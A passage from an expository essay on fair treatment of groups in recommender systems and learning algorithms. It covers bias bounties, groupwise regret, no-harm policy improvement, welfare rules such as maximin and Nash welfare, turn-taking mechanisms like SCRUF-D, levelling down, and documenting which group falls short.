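Eaton and colleagues do this with ordinary reinforcement learning. In each round, a "regulator" measures every group's return under a mix of all the policies so far and puts a large weight on the group furthest below its floor. The learner then trains a new policy using the average of all the weights so far and adds it to the mix. The method resembles the patching loop, but it checks every group in each round and keeps the earlier policies.

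The method was tested on a small network in which a simulated traveller earns 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 per step, depending on which of three groups of locations it is in. The highest total comes from going to a 0.3 location and staying there, which leaves the other two groups with almost nothing. With a floor of 0.04 per step for each group, the mix met all three floors within a few rounds and continued to meet them. If the traveller could move freely, it would have to spend 40%, 20% and 13% of its steps in the three groups, respectively, to meet the floors. Even if it spent the remaining steps at the best locations, the total would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 per step.

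A test with three groups provides little evidence about the large collections of overlapping groups that Eaton and colleagues' theory covers. The version they tested is guaranteed to converge only in the limit and can be extremely slow in the worst case. A mix can also contain policies that badly neglect someone. To address this, Eaton and colleagues penalise each policy's shortfalls without crediting its surpluses. In the four-group example, this rules out a mix of four one-item policies but allows a single policy that shows each item on a quarter of requests.

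### How a bias bounty works

Software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a similar scheme for predictive models. Each submission contains a rule that picks out a group and a new model that predicts better for that group. The new model shows that predictions for the group can be improved. Poor performance alone doesn't show this, because some groups, such as blurry photographs in an image classifier, are hard to predict.

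The organisers process each submission as follows:

1. They test the claim on holdout data, which the proposer has never seen. They multiply the group's share of people by the fall in its average loss (a measure of error between 0 and 1) and accept the submission if the result is large enough.
2. They use the new model for members of that group and leave everyone else's predictions alone.
3. They measure every previously repaired group again. If one now does worse than it did under an earlier version of the system, they add a pointer that sends its members back to that version.
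4. Since a pointer can harm another repaired group, they repeat the third step until no such group is worse off by more than a small tolerance.

The result is a "pointer decision list". To make a prediction, the system checks the list from the newest entry to the oldest and stops at the first entry whose group includes the person. That entry holds either a model or a pointer to an earlier place in the list.

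Suppose there are 100 people. The first accepted submission is for women, and the second is for people under 25. The numbers of wrong predictions in the table are invented.

| Version | Young women (20) | Older women (30) | Young men (20) | Older men (30) | Error rate, all women | Error rate, all under 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 30% | 30% |
| After the fix for women | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 16% | 20% |
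| After the fix for under-25s | 5 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 22% | 15% |
| After a pointer for women | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 16% | 7.5% |

The second fix helps young people as a whole but harms young women, which raises the error rate for women from 16% to 22%. The pointer then returns all women to the previous version, while young men keep the new model. The error rate for women goes back to 16%, and the rate for people under 25 is 7.5%, down from 20% before the second fix.

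This always works with two groups. The second fix can harm women only by harming young women, and it passed the test for under-25s only because young men gained more than young women lost. The pointer cancels the young women's loss while keeping the young men's gain.

Applying the fix for women again would have had the same effect here, but not in general. If another fix had improved predictions for women in the meantime, repeating the original one would undo that improvement. A pointer avoids this because it can refer to the best version so far.

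Trade-offs between groups disappear because the system grows with each repair. A decision list can use a different model for each group, whereas a single model of fixed size may have to do worse for one group to do better for another.

### The limit on repairs

This process can't go on forever. Suppose every accepted repair covers at least a share m of people and lowers their average loss by at least d. Nobody else's predictions change, so each repair lowers the average loss of the whole population by at least m × d. That average starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so the number of repairs is at most

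1 / (m × d)

With m = 0.05 and d = 0.04, each repair lowers the overall loss by at least 0.002, so there can be at most 500 repairs. If the original model's loss is 0.28, the limit is 140. Pointers count towards the limit because each must also lower the loss by at least 0.002.

The organisers can only estimate the improvement from the holdout data, so Globus-Harris and colleagues use an acceptance test that lets through some repairs worth only half the target. This doubles the limit to 1,000. If an organisation pays in proportion to m × d, the limit also lets it budget for the most it could have to pay.

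When the repairs stop, either the model is close to the best possible or nobody has managed to find a further improvement. The model may still serve some groups badly, because the holdout data can't reveal problems that involve people it doesn't include or information nobody collected. If a group's error rate stays high after many people have tried to lower it, Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest treating that as a sign that the group needs better data.

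### Tests on census data

The researchers tried the method on American census records, with tasks such as predicting employment in New York and income in Oregon. They started with a deliberately crude model and submitted 11 groups one at a time, each defined by race, sex or age. With each group, they submitted a decision tree trained only on that group.

After a group was fixed, its error rate never rose on the holdout data. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method used the same data to decide when a group needed a pointer. It does show that repairs were often needed, so overlapping fixes regularly interfered with each other.

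The result most relevant to the patching loop is that one group got worse before anyone had submitted it. In Oregon, the error rate for a group that combined Native Americans, Native Alaskans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders rose markedly when the researchers added fixes for young and middle-aged people. The pointers didn't protect this group because they covered only groups already on the list. Chance may explain part of the rise, since the holdout data contained only about 110 members of the group and each changed prediction moved its error rate by nearly a percentage point. Still, successive fixes harmed a group they weren't aimed at, and an organisation that checked only the groups it had repaired would have missed it.

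The order of the repairs also mattered. When the researchers submitted the New York groups in a different order, the overall error rate changed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the rate for Black residents changed by 6.5 points. The holdout data included about 4,800 Black residents, so a change that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The guarantee protects the gains a group has made, but doesn't ensure that they are as large as they could be.

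Some small groups did best with models trained on other people's records. In one New York run, pointers sent Black and Native American residents to a version of the model created by the fix for older people, because it was more accurate for them than trees trained only on their own records. Training a separate model for a small group may therefore be a poor repair.

### Two classroom bounties

In 2022, 83 students in 36 teams tried the scheme in a university course. Teams that combined their own ideas about groups with automated searches did better than teams that relied on automation alone. One of the most successful teams had 15 repairs accepted and cut the overall error rate from 27.96% to 16.68%. The first two repairs, for men and for women, accounted for 97% of that improvement. Later repairs were for much narrower groups, such as estate agents or people over 30 working unpaid in a family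 business.

The last repair applied to 0.09% of people and cut their error rate from 56% to 32%. These figures are consistent with a group of about 25 people making six fewer mistakes. The event ran without the safeguards against overfitting to the holdout data, so some of the small late gains may not be real.

Each team in that event worked on its own copy of the model. *Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a second event, in which 139 students in 45 teams repaired a shared model that predicted incomes in the southern United States. They made 6,914 submissions, 3,137 of them from one team that had automated the process. The organisers accepted 20, from 11 teams. The shared model's final error was only about 0.01% lower than that of the best team's own model, even though the shared model started as a good model trained by the organisers, while each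 team's own model started by predicting the average income for everyone. The event therefore shows that the scheme can run with many participants, but gives little evidence that pooling their repairs produces a better model.

### Where the guarantee stops

These guarantees rely on the fact that a better prediction for one person takes nothing from anyone else. But a recommender's groups may share a limited resource. Suppose a service can give out 100 discounts a day, and a new policy for group D uses 60 of them instead of 20. Group A's members now get 40 instead of 80, although their own policy hasn't changed. A pointer can't help them because they have no earlier policy to return to.

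Actions also change what happens later. If designers repair the policy for new users by showing them sensational clips, those users may watch more in their first month and then become dissatisfied regular users. The return for regular users then falls, even though the designers haven't changed the policy for that group.

Repairs are also harder to check for a recommender than for a prediction task, because a recommender's log contains responses only to the items it showed. To judge a policy that would have shown other items, the designers need a live test or a statistical correction. Holdout data for a prediction task contains the right answers, so the organisers can score any model on it.

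The argument for a limit on repairs also works with a different measure of progress. Designers can add up every group's shortfall below its floor and accept a patch only if the total falls by at least a fixed amount. In the invented history with floors of 0.2, the total shortfall was 0.12 at the start, 0.08 after the patch for D and 0.04 after the patch for C. The patches were making progress, although each one left a different group neglected. If each patch had to reduce the total by at least 0.01, there could be at most 12 patches. In the four-round cycle, the total was 0.6 in every round, so the designers would have rejected every change after the first policy. This rule guarantees that patching ends, but some groups may still be below their floors when it does.

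### Guarantees for decisions made in sequence

Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret*, extend guarantees for overlapping groups to predictions made one after another, as people arrive. Their method runs one learner per group. When someone arrives, it chooses at random among the learners for that person's groups, favouring those with better records, and all of those learners then update on the outcome. For every group at once, the total loss exceeds that of the best single model for the group by a limited amount. Combining the learners adds an excess of order

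√(T × ln G)

where T is the number of group members who have arrived and G is the number of groups. The extra loss per person shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The researchers compared the new method with ordinary online regression, which fits one linear model to everyone. On artificial data, the ordinary method did well overall, but its loss on each group kept growing relative to that group's best model. The new method did better for every group. It also did better on records of medical costs, and for some groups it beat the best linear model, because people who belong to several groups benefit from several learners.

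This covers people who arrive in sequence, but not the effects of decisions. The method compares its loss with that of other models on the people who actually arrived, so if a bad prediction drives someone away, the comparison leaves out the later visits they would have made. It also assumes that the system learns afterwards how well every possible prediction would have done.

The method must go through every group each time, which is impractical with millions of groups. *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning* (2024) avoids listing them, but its guarantee can be weak for small groups. In one setting, the limit on a group's excess loss grows with the square root of the group's visits times the fourth root of all visits. With a million visits in total, that limit is uninformative for any group with fewer than 1,000 visits.

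Eaton and colleagues' method does account for the effects of actions on later states. So does *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, which proves that, with high probability, the gap between any two groups' returns stays within a set limit in every training episode. But its method has to start from a policy that already satisfies the limit, and designers may not have one if a group is being neglected. A limit on gaps also can't replace floors, because it can be met by lowering the returns of better-served groups.

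### No-harm conditions

Designers can instead require that a new policy be at least as good as the old one for every group. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) develops such a rule for several objectives, which could be group returns. Testing only the weighted sum of returns could miss a group's loss. If two groups' returns go from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.2, their sum rises from 1.0 to 1.1 while the second group loses more than half of its return.

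Their method uses records of decisions made by the old policy. It looks for the policy with the highest weighted sum that satisfies two conditions in every state:

- It may depart from the old policy only a little where the records are sparse, and more where they are plentiful.
- According to the records, its choice of actions must be at least as good as the old policy's for each objective separately.

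With high probability, no objective then falls by more than

ε × V / (1 − γ)

where ε is the permitted departure from the old policy, V is the largest possible return, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of each later step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the permitted fall is V itself, so the guarantee is empty. A smaller ε gives real protection but leaves less room for improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which develops the single-objective version, acknowledges that requiring improvement over the old policy leads to conservative results.

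This caution could harm the people a repair is meant to help. The method stays closest to the old policy where records are sparse, and a neglected group often has few records because its members rarely use the service.

A strict no-harm rule can also block a repair that meets every floor. In the four-group example, returns are 0.40, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.08, and D can gain only if another group loses, so designers who allowed no losses would have to leave D at 0.08. A better condition is that no group may fall below its floor, or below its old return if that was already lower. Designers could then move 0.12 from A to D, leaving returns of 0.28, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20.

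Other researchers limit how often a policy harms individuals. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) limits the probability that a decision leaves someone worse off than no treatment would have. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a similar harm rate for sequences of decisions, measured against an existing policy. But a limit for the whole population doesn't protect each group. If it allows harm to 5% of users and group D makes up 5% of users, the policy could harm every member of D. Designers would need a separate limit for each group.

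### Finding groups that nobody has listed

The Oregon result shows why a list of known groups isn't enough. Globus-Harris and colleagues also automate the search for more groups. For each person, a second model can keep the current prediction or replace it. Keeping it scores 0, correcting a mistake scores 1, and introducing a mistake scores −1. After training, the people whose predictions the second model would replace form a new group, and the replacement predictions are the repair.

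The researchers tested this on income data from 13 states, without telling the search which groups to look for. The search usually stopped after two to five repairs. On the 11 familiar groups, the error rate averaged 1.8 percentage points higher than when the researchers submitted those groups directly, although the automated search did better on average for 5 of the 11. It is a reasonable backup, but the groups it finds can be hard to describe, and the student events suggest that people notice things it misses.

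Designers of a recommender could adapt the idea to look for displacement. They could randomly assign users to the old or new policy, which would separate the effect of the new policy from other changes over time. They could then train a model to predict which kinds of user do worse under the new policy, and test its predictions on a second set of users to check whether the losses are real.

Sometimes the spread of individual gains can rule out harm to any large group. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that a change helps every subgroup with at least a share w of the population if

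standard deviation of the gains < average gain × √(w / (1 − w))

This holds for any subgroup of that size, whether or not anyone has thought of it, because a large subgroup can't be far below average unless the gains vary a lot. But the condition is hard to satisfy for small groups. To protect every group with 5% of users, the average gain has to be at least about 4.4 times the standard deviation. If users gain 0.04 on average, the standard deviation can be at most about 0.009. Few reward patches are likely to help everyone so evenly, so most will still need a search for groups that lost.

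### The cost of many groups

Small groups are hard to check. Suppose a repair covers 5% of people and a holdout set of 10,000 includes 500 of them. If the new model corrects 60 mistakes and introduces 40, the group has 20 fewer errors, with a standard error of about 10. This is only moderate evidence for a repair that meets the minimum in the earlier example.

A guarantee that covers many submissions requires far more data, because proposers learn something about the holdout set each time the organisers accept or reject a repair, and can use it to tailor the next one. Globus-Harris and colleagues give a sample size that is sufficient even in the worst case. For a target improvement of 0.002, 1,000 submissions and a 5% chance of failure, it is more than 50 billion people. Coarser repairs require much less data, but an organisation that wants to fix small groups can't rely on the formula and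 should confirm its repairs on fresh data. Allowing a thousand times as many submissions would require only about 65% more data.

Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If designers check 1,000 groups that a patch hasn't harmed and use a 5% significance level, about 50 will seem to have lost. Testing each group at a 0.005% level would lower the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but the designers would need roughly 3.6 times as much data on each group to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a real loss.

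Learning slows down too, though perhaps less than expected. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning a near-optimal policy for each of M rewards takes about log M times as many episodes as learning one, and that no method can do much better. Going from 10 rewards to 1,000 would roughly triple the number of episodes. This count covers learning a separate policy for each reward, so it doesn't include the work of finding one policy that meets every floor. For the no-harm rule, Satija and colleagues find that the margin of error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of objectives. Going from 4 groups to 400 would at most about double it.

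Designers can reduce these drawbacks by measuring many groups but putting extra weight only on those below or near their floors. A group well above its floor doesn't need its own term until its measured return approaches the floor.

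## Choices when some group must fall short

Once designers have proved that no policy can meet every floor, another patch can only change which group falls short. They have to decide which group that will be and how large a shortfall to accept. Putting the decision off means more patches, each of which takes work and brings a new set of complaints.

### The price of another round

In *A Theory of Learning with Competing Objectives and User Feedback*, Awasthi, Cortes and colleagues model something close to the patching loop as movement between states of a graph. Each point is a criterion, such as one group's floor, and a line joins any two criteria that can't both hold. In each period, the designers can leave the system alone or spend resources to fix one criterion, which unfixes every criterion joined to it. They then incur a loss that reflects users' complaints about the result.

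Suppose groups A, B and C each have a floor, but the system can meet only one at a time. Complaints cost 5 a month when it meets A's floor, 4 when it meets B's and 6 when it meets C's. Each fix costs 3. If the designers fix A, B and C in turn, one a month, three months cost (3 + 5) + (3 + 4) + (3 + 6) = 24, an average of 8 a month, or 96 a year. If they fix B once and stop, the first year costs 3 + (12 × 4) = 51.

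The best long-run policy in this model is always to move to the state with the lowest expected loss and stay there. Staying with B would give a lower loss than continuing the cycle even if fixes added no loss, since complaints average 5 a month over the cycle.

This result depends on complaints staying at the same level however long a group waits. Awasthi and colleagues mention growing losses as a possible extension, and such losses could reverse the conclusion. Suppose each unserved group's complaints add a loss of 2 in its first month of waiting, 4 in its second and so on. Once the cycle is under way, one group is always in its first month of waiting and another in its second, so complaints add 6 and the fix adds 3, for a total loss of 9 a month. If the designers stay with B, the monthly loss from the other two groups' complaints is 4, then 8, then 12, and keeps rising.

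The designers don't know the losses in advance, and they can't try every state because 20 criteria can produce more than a million combinations. In the simplest version of the model, the complaints about a criterion depend only on whether it is fixed, so 20 criteria have just 40 unknown averages. The algorithm for this version makes optimistic estimates of the losses, moves to the state that looks best and stays there for a while before reconsidering, which limits the number of fixes. Its guarantee bounds how much worse it does in total than the best policy. Halving the bound on the average gap per period takes four times as many periods, ignoring a slowly growing factor. If complaints about one criterion can also depend on another, a second algorithm needs eight times as many, which is slow for a team that retrains once a month.

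Awasthi and colleagues tested the simpler algorithm on census records, using a classifier that predicts income. The five criteria were overall accuracy and two measures of performance for each of two racial groups. The algorithm soon settled on the state with the lowest average loss. They simulated the complaints from test records, so the experiment doesn't show how real users would respond.

The model also requires the incompatibilities to be known. Awasthi and colleagues suggest finding them by measuring how past fixes affected other criteria, but a patch history can show conflicts that don't exist. In the invented history of the four-group recommender, each patch left another group below its floor of 0.2, although equal shares would have met all four floors. Designers who drew lines between those floors in the graph would accept avoidable, permanent neglect. A conflict can also involve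 more than two groups. With floors of 0.3, any three groups can reach their floors together, but all four can't. The graph then needs a point for "A, B and C all reach their floors", with a line joining it to the point for D's floor.

How the designers measure the loss matters as much as the graph. Awasthi and colleagues point out that counting complaints risks favouring the groups that complain most. A group whose members leave without complaining would appear to have lost nothing. In the experiment, the loss depended on how badly the classifier violated each criterion, not on the number of complaints. Coordinated users could also flood a service with complaints to get a new criterion added. Human reviewers can reject some of these complaints, but the model doesn't cover strategic behaviour.

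A criterion in the model is either fixed or not, so missing a floor by 0.01 counts the same as missing it by 0.3 unless the designers add intermediate thresholds. The designers also need a way to compare a large loss for one group with small losses for several.

### Four rules and four different answers

Suppose each of three groups has a floor of 5, and the designers must choose one of four policies without mixing them. The floors sum to 15, but no policy has a total return above 14, so at least one group must fall short.

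| Policy | A | B | C | Total | Lowest return | Product | Generalised Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 3 | 1 | **14** | 1 | 30 | 2.5 |
| X | 7 | 4 | 2 | 13 | 2 | **56** | 3.1 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 50 | **3.2** |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | **3** | 27 | 3.0 |

All four policies are on the Pareto frontier, and each is the best by one of the rules.

Maximising the total leads to W, which produces the most benefit overall. Ordinary reinforcement learning can do this with a simple sum. But the total ignores who benefits, so C's return of 1 is acceptable as long as A gains enough. If the groups differ in size, the designers must also decide whether to add up group averages or individual users' returns, which can change the result.

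Maximin means maximising the lowest return, which leads to Z. It gives the worst-off group the strongest protection and allows inequality only where removing it wouldn't help that group. But other groups can lose far more than that group gains. When moving from Y to Z, A and B lose 2 each and C gains only 1, and maximin would still require the move if C gained 0.01. Maximin also makes the choice depend heavily on one measurement, often that of a small group with noisy data.

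Nash welfare is the product of the returns, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms, and it is highest for X. It weighs proportional changes. Going from Y to X raises A's return by 40% and lowers B's by 20%, and 1.4 × 0.8 is more than 1. This helps when groups' returns are in different units, because measuring A's return in minutes instead of hours would multiply every product by 60 and leave the choice unchanged. But Nash welfare does depend on where the scale starts. Adding 5 to A's return under every policy changes none of the differences between policies, yet Y then beats X by 100 to 96. The rule also fails if a return can be negative.

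The generalised Gini function gives the largest weight to the lowest return. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it favours Y, which scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2. Every group counts, and the designers can set how much more the worse-off groups count. Equal weights would rank the options by total return, and putting all the weight on the lowest return would reproduce maximin. It is hard to justify any particular weights, and changing them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 makes X beat Y by 3.6 to 3.5. The returns must also be in comparable units, because measuring A's return in minutes would make W the winner.

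A single setting can cover most of this range. With α-fairness, the designers maximise the sum of

x^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

over the groups, where x is a group's return, and use log x when α is 1. An α of 0 gives the total, 1 gives Nash welfare, and very large values approach maximin. In the example, W wins when α is 0, X when it is 1 or 2, Y when it is 3 and Z when it is 4. The formula makes it easy to adjust the trade-off, but it gives no reason to prefer 2 to 4.

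None of these rules takes the floors into account. In the four-group recommender with floors of 0.3, maximin, Nash welfare and generalised Gini all give equal shares, which put every group at 0.25, below its floor. If a floor marks the level below which people get nothing useful from the service, it may be better to keep three groups at 0.3 and leave one at 0.1. If it is only a target, spreading the shortfall seems fairer.

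### Learning the weights from a fixed set of records

If designers trained directly for one of these rules, they would not have to search for suitable weights. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this with offline reinforcement learning, in which the system learns only from records of past behaviour. The method learns a weight for each objective during training. For Nash welfare, each weight settles at 1 divided by the objective's return, so an objective with half the return of another gets twice the weight.

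Those weights generally wouldn't work in an ordinary linear reward, because many policies could tie for the best score, as they do on a flat frontier. FairDICE also penalises policies for departing from the recorded behaviour. Kim and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, the linear reward and the welfare rule have the same unique best policy.

In one test, an agent starts in one of four rooms and can reach a goal in each of the others. It was trained on records of 300 random runs. Training to maximise total return produced a policy that favoured the nearest goal, with a return of 0.086. Training for Nash welfare reduced the total to 0.082, about 5% less, but the agent reached the three goals almost equally often. Jain's index, which is 1 when returns are equal and 1/3 when one of the three goals accounts for all of the return, rose from 0.500 to 0.996.

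FairDICE's results on simulated robots turned out to be wrong. When Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, tried to replicate them, they found an error in the code that gave every recorded action the same weight. The program was therefore only imitating the records, and the fairness rule had no effect on what it learned. Nobody had noticed because imitation worked well on those tasks, perhaps since the policies that produced the records behaved similarly whatever mix of objectives they pursued. Kim and colleagues confirmed the error. The room experiment used different code, and its main results held up.

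After Adema and colleagues corrected the error, performance depended heavily on the strength of the penalty for departing from the records. Most settings did worse than plain imitation, and no single setting worked across tasks. Designers can find a good setting by testing policies on users, but they learn offline mainly to avoid such tests.

The replication also included a simulated society of 100 people in five overlapping groups, where a government repeatedly divides one unit of benefit. Groups that do well get better options later, so inequality leads to more inequality. FairDICE came close to a policy designed to be fair when it was trained on records of random decisions, but it failed when the records came from a government that always favoured one group. This is discouraging for a service that keeps patching its reward function, because its records come from policies that neglected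 someone.

### Taking turns and drawing lots

Designers can give different groups priority at different times instead of settling on one compromise. *And the Winner Is* (Sonboli, Burke and colleagues, 2020) uses lotteries to do this in a recommender. *Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice* (Aird, Farastu and colleagues, 2023) develops the idea into a system called SCRUF-D. Their main example is Kiva, a non-profit site where people lend small sums to borrowers, mostly in developing countries.

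Each fairness concern has its own small program that scores how fairly recent recommendations have treated the concern, estimates how open the current user is to the relevant loans, and rates each loan. When a user arrives, the system uses the first two results to choose which concerns will affect the recommendations. It then combines those concerns' loan ratings with the user's predicted preferences. *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (2023) treats the choice of concerns as a problem of matching concerns with arriving users.

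Aird and colleagues illustrate the system with six loans and four concerns: health, Africa, gender balance and large loans. The system draws one concern for each user. That concern's ratings make up a quarter of each loan's final score, and the user's predicted ratings make up the rest. For the first user, the system draws health. A health loan with a predicted rating of 0.3 scores 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475 and moves to the top of the list, just above the user's favourite at 0.45. That list contains no African loans, so the Africa concern has a high chance of being drawn next. It is drawn for the second user, and an African loan takes the last of three places. By the third user every concern is satisfied, so the system does not change the recommendations.

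Taking turns resembles the rotation that repeated reweighting causes, but each turn lasts for one user instead of one round of retraining. The system only reorders a finished list, so an organisation can add a concern or change its priority without retraining, which makes turns much less work than patches. In the graph example, turns would still produce more complaints than staying with B, so the reason to use them is fairness to A and C.

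Aird, S̆tefancová and colleagues (2024) explored several mechanisms of this kind and combined different definitions of fairness in one system. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) reports that work on SCRUF-D repeatedly finds a tension between fairness and accuracy, and that the balance between them varies with the rule used to combine the preferences. It says its own experiments leave out SCRUF-D because the mechanism would require designing and calibrating the concerns separately for each of four datasets.

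Turn-taking can also put new groups at a disadvantage. SCRUF-D tends to intervene with users whose past choices are varied, since they are more likely to accept an unusual loan. Those users may then get less accurate lists than people with narrow tastes. Aird and colleagues recognise this danger and list a fair division of lost accuracy between groups of lenders as a possible fairness concern. Sonboli and colleagues studied fairness only towards the people whose items the system recommends, so their experiments don't show whether such a division would work for groups of users.

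In the four-group recommender with floors of 0.3, the designers could give three groups 0.3 and one group 0.1, changing which group gets 0.1 each month. Each group would then average 0.25, the same as with permanent equal shares, and the total shortfall would be 0.2 every month in both cases. Each group would have three acceptable months and one very bad one. Taking turns is better if small shortfalls make the service useless, but worse if one bad month drives people away.

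### An average for people who come only once

Equal average treatment over time does little for someone who uses a service once. A daily viewer who sees nothing interesting this morning can expect better recommendations tomorrow, but a family looking for a flat may leave before its group's turn comes. On Kiva, a region's loans can get a fair share of recommendations over a year even if one borrower there never appears on anyone's list. Sonboli and colleagues aim for fairness over the whole history rather than in each list, so their measure would not show this problem.

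A lottery is easier to defend than a monthly rota. If the system draws afresh for each person, everyone has a chance, whereas under a rota someone who arrives in the wrong month has none. A rota can also favour one group by accident, for example if students always arrive in September and their turn always comes in March. But an equal chance is a weak consolation when the stakes are high, as they are for medical care but not for film recommendations.

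When a list has several places, designers can sometimes give each person a guarantee. Aird and colleagues' Africa concern is satisfied only if every list includes at least one African loan, while their health concern depends on the proportion of health loans over time. They make a similar distinction for news, where readers might expect regional balance over several weeks but a range of political views each day. Designers should therefore first decide how long each group can reasonably wait, then choose the period to average over, which for one-time users is a single visit.

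### Is it ever right to make the better-off worse off?

Levelling down makes one group worse off without helping another, so it lacks the gain that can justify a trade-off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that common fairness methods encourage levelling down, and that it is rarely justified.

They imagine a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The designers can flag more of the uncertain cases among Black patients as high risk. This catches more cancers but also sends more healthy people for checks, and at some point further changes would produce too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the designers can still close it by flagging fewer white patients, but then the system misses more of their cancers and no Black patient is better off.

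Methods that maximise accuracy while requiring equality tend to do this. Changing a low-confidence prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, so the way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy is to change low-confidence predictions in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other. Raising only the lower group would mean changing higher-confidence predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits and found that the better-off group lost in each. They acknowledge that this alone doesn't prove levelling down, because the loss might have been necessary for the other group's gain.

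Moving from policy Y to policy Z lowers the returns for A and B from 5 to 3, but it isn't levelling down, because C's return rises from 2 to 3. Lowering A and B to 2 while C stays at 2 would be levelling down. Both changes end with a gap of zero, so the gap alone can't distinguish them. The paired-ad audit of Meta's housing system shows why each group's own result matters, because both groups sometimes lost reach.

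Philosophers have used similar cases to argue against egalitarianism. If equality is all that matters, abolishing public housing would be a good way to end unequal access to it. One reply is that this change would be better in one respect, because people would be more equal, but not better overall. Most egalitarians can say this because they also care about welfare. The defence is reasonable, but it doesn't help designers who measure success only by the size of a gap.

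Egalitarians can also point out that inequality may itself cause harm, such as stigma or resentment. Some advantages matter only in comparison with other people's. If a job site shows vacancies to group A a day earlier than to group D, delaying A's alerts gives D a better chance of being hired, even though D's alerts arrive no sooner. D's measured return might stay the same if it counts only the quality of the alerts. The designers would then have measured the wrong thing, and what looks like levelling down would help D.

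This defence is much weaker for cancer screening, because missing one patient's cancer doesn't help another. Mittelstadt and colleagues also argue that deliberately worsening a service shows a lack of equal concern and can cause stigma and damage solidarity. They propose minimum acceptable rates for each group, much like floors. The proposal doesn't settle who should fall short when the floors can't all be met, but it still rules out losses that help nobody. Anyone who defends a loss to one group should have to name the people it benefits.

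### Changing what is possible

A proof that the floors cannot all be met holds only for the present resources, inventory and information. Improving one of these may take less effort than years of patching. In the graph example, fixes alone take 36 units of effort a year, and the same effort might remove a conflict.

In the four-group recommender, floors of 0.3 require 1.2 items per request, which the designers could provide by showing a second item on one request in five. They could also look for a new item that C and D both value at 1. Showing it on 40% of requests, and A's and B's items on 30% each, would meet every floor with some room to spare. Better information about users, such as a first click that suggests someone's group, can have a similar effect.

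The weights used to prove that the floors are unreachable can also be used to compare smaller concessions. In the example with the two-part item, the proof used weights of 2/3 on A and 1/3 on D, and the floors were too high by 0.033. Lowering A's floor by 0.05 closes the gap, and so does lowering D's by 0.1. The same reduction does twice as much for A's floor as for D's because A's item takes up two requests. Designers can use the weights to calculate what each concession would achieve, but not to decide which group should make it.

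Some limits lie outside the recommender or model. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite blood-oxygen monitors that gave falsely high readings for patients from ethnic minorities during the COVID-19 pandemic, which delayed their treatment. A better device, better records or easier access to care could help those patients without harming anyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues worry that closing a gap on paper takes attention away from such improvements.

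Adding resources in one place can reduce them elsewhere in ways that are easy to miss. A second recommendation may crowd out something else on the page, and a larger budget for one service may mean a smaller one for another. Designers should include these effects when they recalculate what is achievable, or they may shift the neglect to a group that uses a different part of the service.

### A record of who loses

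If the designers choose policy Y, a record of the decision could begin like this:

| Group | Floor | Return under Y | Shortfall | Highest return under any of the four policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The last column shows that C could have had 3, and the record should add that A and B would then each have had 2 less. It should also give the evidence that the floors are unreachable, the rule and weights behind the choice, the improvements the designers considered, and the name of whoever approved the result. A gap or a total wouldn't be enough, because neither identifies the group that lost.

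The approval shouldn't come from the engineers alone. Aird and colleagues recommend that an organisation consult its mission and the people affected before deciding which fairness concerns to include, and Kiva's concerns came partly from interviews. People within one service can mean different things by fairness. Some may want to compensate borrowers who struggle to attract lenders, while others may want to reward loans that do the most good, so the choice of rule is worth discussing too.

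It is better to choose the rule before calculating the results. Each of the four policies is best under some plausible rule, so anyone who sees the table first can choose a policy and then find a rule to justify it. The designers could still change the rule later, but they would have to record and explain the change.

The record should also have a review date and a list of changes that would trigger an earlier review, such as new inventory, a larger budget or a rise in departures from group C. When C's members complain, the team can then check whether anything has changed since the decision. If nothing has, a patch for C would reopen the decision, and whoever approved that decision should choose whether to reopen it.
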